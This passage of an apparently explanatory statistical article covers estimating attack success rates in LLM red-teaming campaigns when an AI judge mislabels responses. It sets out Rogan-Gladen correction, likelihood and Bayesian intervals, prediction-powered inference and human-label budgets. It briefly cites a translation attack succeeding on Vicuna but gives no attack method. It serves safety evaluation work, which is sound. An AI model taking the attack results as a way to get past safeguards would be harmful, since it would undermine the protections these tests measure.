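SE(p̂) = √( r̂(1 − r̂)/n + (1 − p̂)² × f̂(1 − f̂)/m₀ + p̂² × ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m₁ ) / (ŝ − f̂)

The first term under the root is the campaign's sampling error. The second and third come from the estimates of the false-positive rate and the sensitivity.

Suppose a judge flags 145 of 10,000 attempts. In the validation sample, it wrongly flagged 5 of 500 harmless responses and correctly flagged 90 of 100 harmful ones. The corrected rate is (1.45% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.51%. Treating the judge's error rates as known gives a 95% interval of 0.24% to 0.77%. The full formula, which includes the uncertainty in those error rates, gives −0.5% to 1.5%. The 500 harmless responses account for 93% of the variance, and the evaluator would need about 6,900 of them to reduce their contribution to that of the 10,000 attempts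 (own arithmetic).

Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between harmful and harmless responses. In this example, the rule gives about 20 harmless responses per harmful one, while minimising the standard error directly gives about 65. The results differ because the rule uses the observed rate in place of the true rate, which is only a third as large here. By either calculation, a validation sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses is a poor choice for rare failures.

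### Estimates below zero

If the judge flags fewer responses than its false-positive rate predicts, the corrected estimate is negative. The judge flagged nothing in campaign A, so with the same validation sample the corrected rate is (0 − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or −1.1%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at zero. That avoids impossible rates, but it doesn't solve a more serious problem, which is that subtraction can make the model look safer when the judge is worse. The correction lowers campaign A's exact upper limit from 1.83% to 0.93%, but if the judge's false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, it would lower the limit to 0.37%.

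A likelihood analysis avoids this. It inserts r = sp + f(1 − p) into the binomial likelihood and allows only values of p between 0 and 1. For campaign A, the likelihood is approximately

e^(−200sp) × e^(−200f)

The second factor doesn't contain p, so it changes the height of the curve but not its shape. When nothing was flagged, the range of plausible true rates depends on the judge's sensitivity and hardly at all on its false-positive rate. A sensitivity of 90% raises the exact one-sided upper limit from 1.5% to 1.7%.

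For campaign B, the analyst multiplies the campaign's likelihood by the likelihoods of the two validation counts. For each possible p, the analyst then finds the values of s and f that make this product largest, which gives a curve for p alone. The curve peaks at zero, and the 95% likelihood interval runs from 0% to about 2.5%, compared with 0.17% to 3.06% if every verdict is correct. A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives a highest-density interval from 0% to about 2.7% (own arithmetic). Two flagged responses from such a judge are therefore compatible with a model that never fails. When p is near zero, the likelihood interval still has poor coverage, as it does with a perfect judge.

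### How to use human labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with several alternatives, including a maximum-likelihood fit of the same model and prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate over the whole campaign and subtracts the average difference between the judge's verdicts and human labels in a random subset. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

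In their simulations, intervals that weren't corrected for judge errors had coverage far below the stated 90%, while the corrected intervals mostly came close to it. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned method. On real votes comparing chatbots, they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. But the lowest true rate in the simulations was 10%, so the results don't show how any of these methods performs on rare failures.

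The next table gives rough estimates from the standard-error formulas, assuming 10,000 attempts, a true rate of 0.5%, the judge from the last example, and a budget for 600 human labels (own arithmetic).

| Use of the 600 labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with 500 harmless and 100 harmful responses | 0.52 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random responses | 0.43 |
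| No judge, random responses | 0.29 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.25 |
| All flagged responses (about 145) and 455 random others | 0.12 |

The first two methods do worse than ignoring the judge. This agrees with an analysis by Lee and colleagues, who calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. The judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. On the chatbot votes, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone.

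Reading every flagged response works best because it removes false positives instead of estimating how many there are. It also takes little work when failures are rare; campaign B has only two transcripts to read. Failures among the unflagged responses are harder to rule out. In the table's example, a sample of 455 would usually contain no missed success, and by the rule of three up to 0.66% of unflagged responses could still be harmful, which is more than the true rate. The small standard error therefore overstates how well the method rules out missed failures. An evaluator who wants a low upper limit has to read thousands of apparent refusals or prove the judge's sensitivity in some other way.

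The labelled responses should come from the campaign itself. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true success rate differs between the labelled sample and the campaign. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased in their simulation because it requires only s and f to stay the same. But s and f may change too. Schwinn and colleagues found in their audit that judge accuracy varied with the attack and the model, so error rates measured on last year's model may be wrong for this year's. Chouldechova and colleagues accordingly recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack method.

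Human labels contain errors too. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 labelling assignments by hired workers and agreed with 95% of the decisions on whether a response was harmful. When the true rate is 0.5%, even a small share of wrong labels could distort the estimate, so a second person should read at least the responses the first labelled harmful.

### What intervals can still contribute

Statisticians can accept most of this criticism and still defend the interval, because it shows how much uncertainty would remain even with a perfect judge. After people have confirmed campaign B's two successes, the upper end of its exact interval is still about 30 times the lower end. Judge errors are the larger problem in the translation experiment, where the count moves from 4 to 144, but sampling error may well be the larger problem in a small campaign whose few successes people have checked.

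Intervals and tests also help decide which differences need an explanation. Under the rubric, the translation attack succeeded on three of 50 requests to Vicuna and on none of 50 to Qwen3. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.24, so there is little reason to look for a cause in the models or the judge. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment and claim no statistical significance.

Statisticians can also include judge errors in the model. The joint likelihood for campaign B does this for one judge. A hierarchical model could also let the judge's false-positive rate vary between attacks, just as success rates vary between campaigns. This model would need human labels for several attacks. Otherwise, the prior would determine the estimate of how much the false-positive rate varies.

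Disagreement about the definition of success is harder to model. A validation sample can't measure a judge's error rate until people agree on what the judge should detect, and they might not agree about the seven borderline political requests. An evaluator can publish a separate count for each definition, such as one for responses that don't refuse and another for responses that give useful help. Each count can have its own interval, but the evaluator should not pool the counts.
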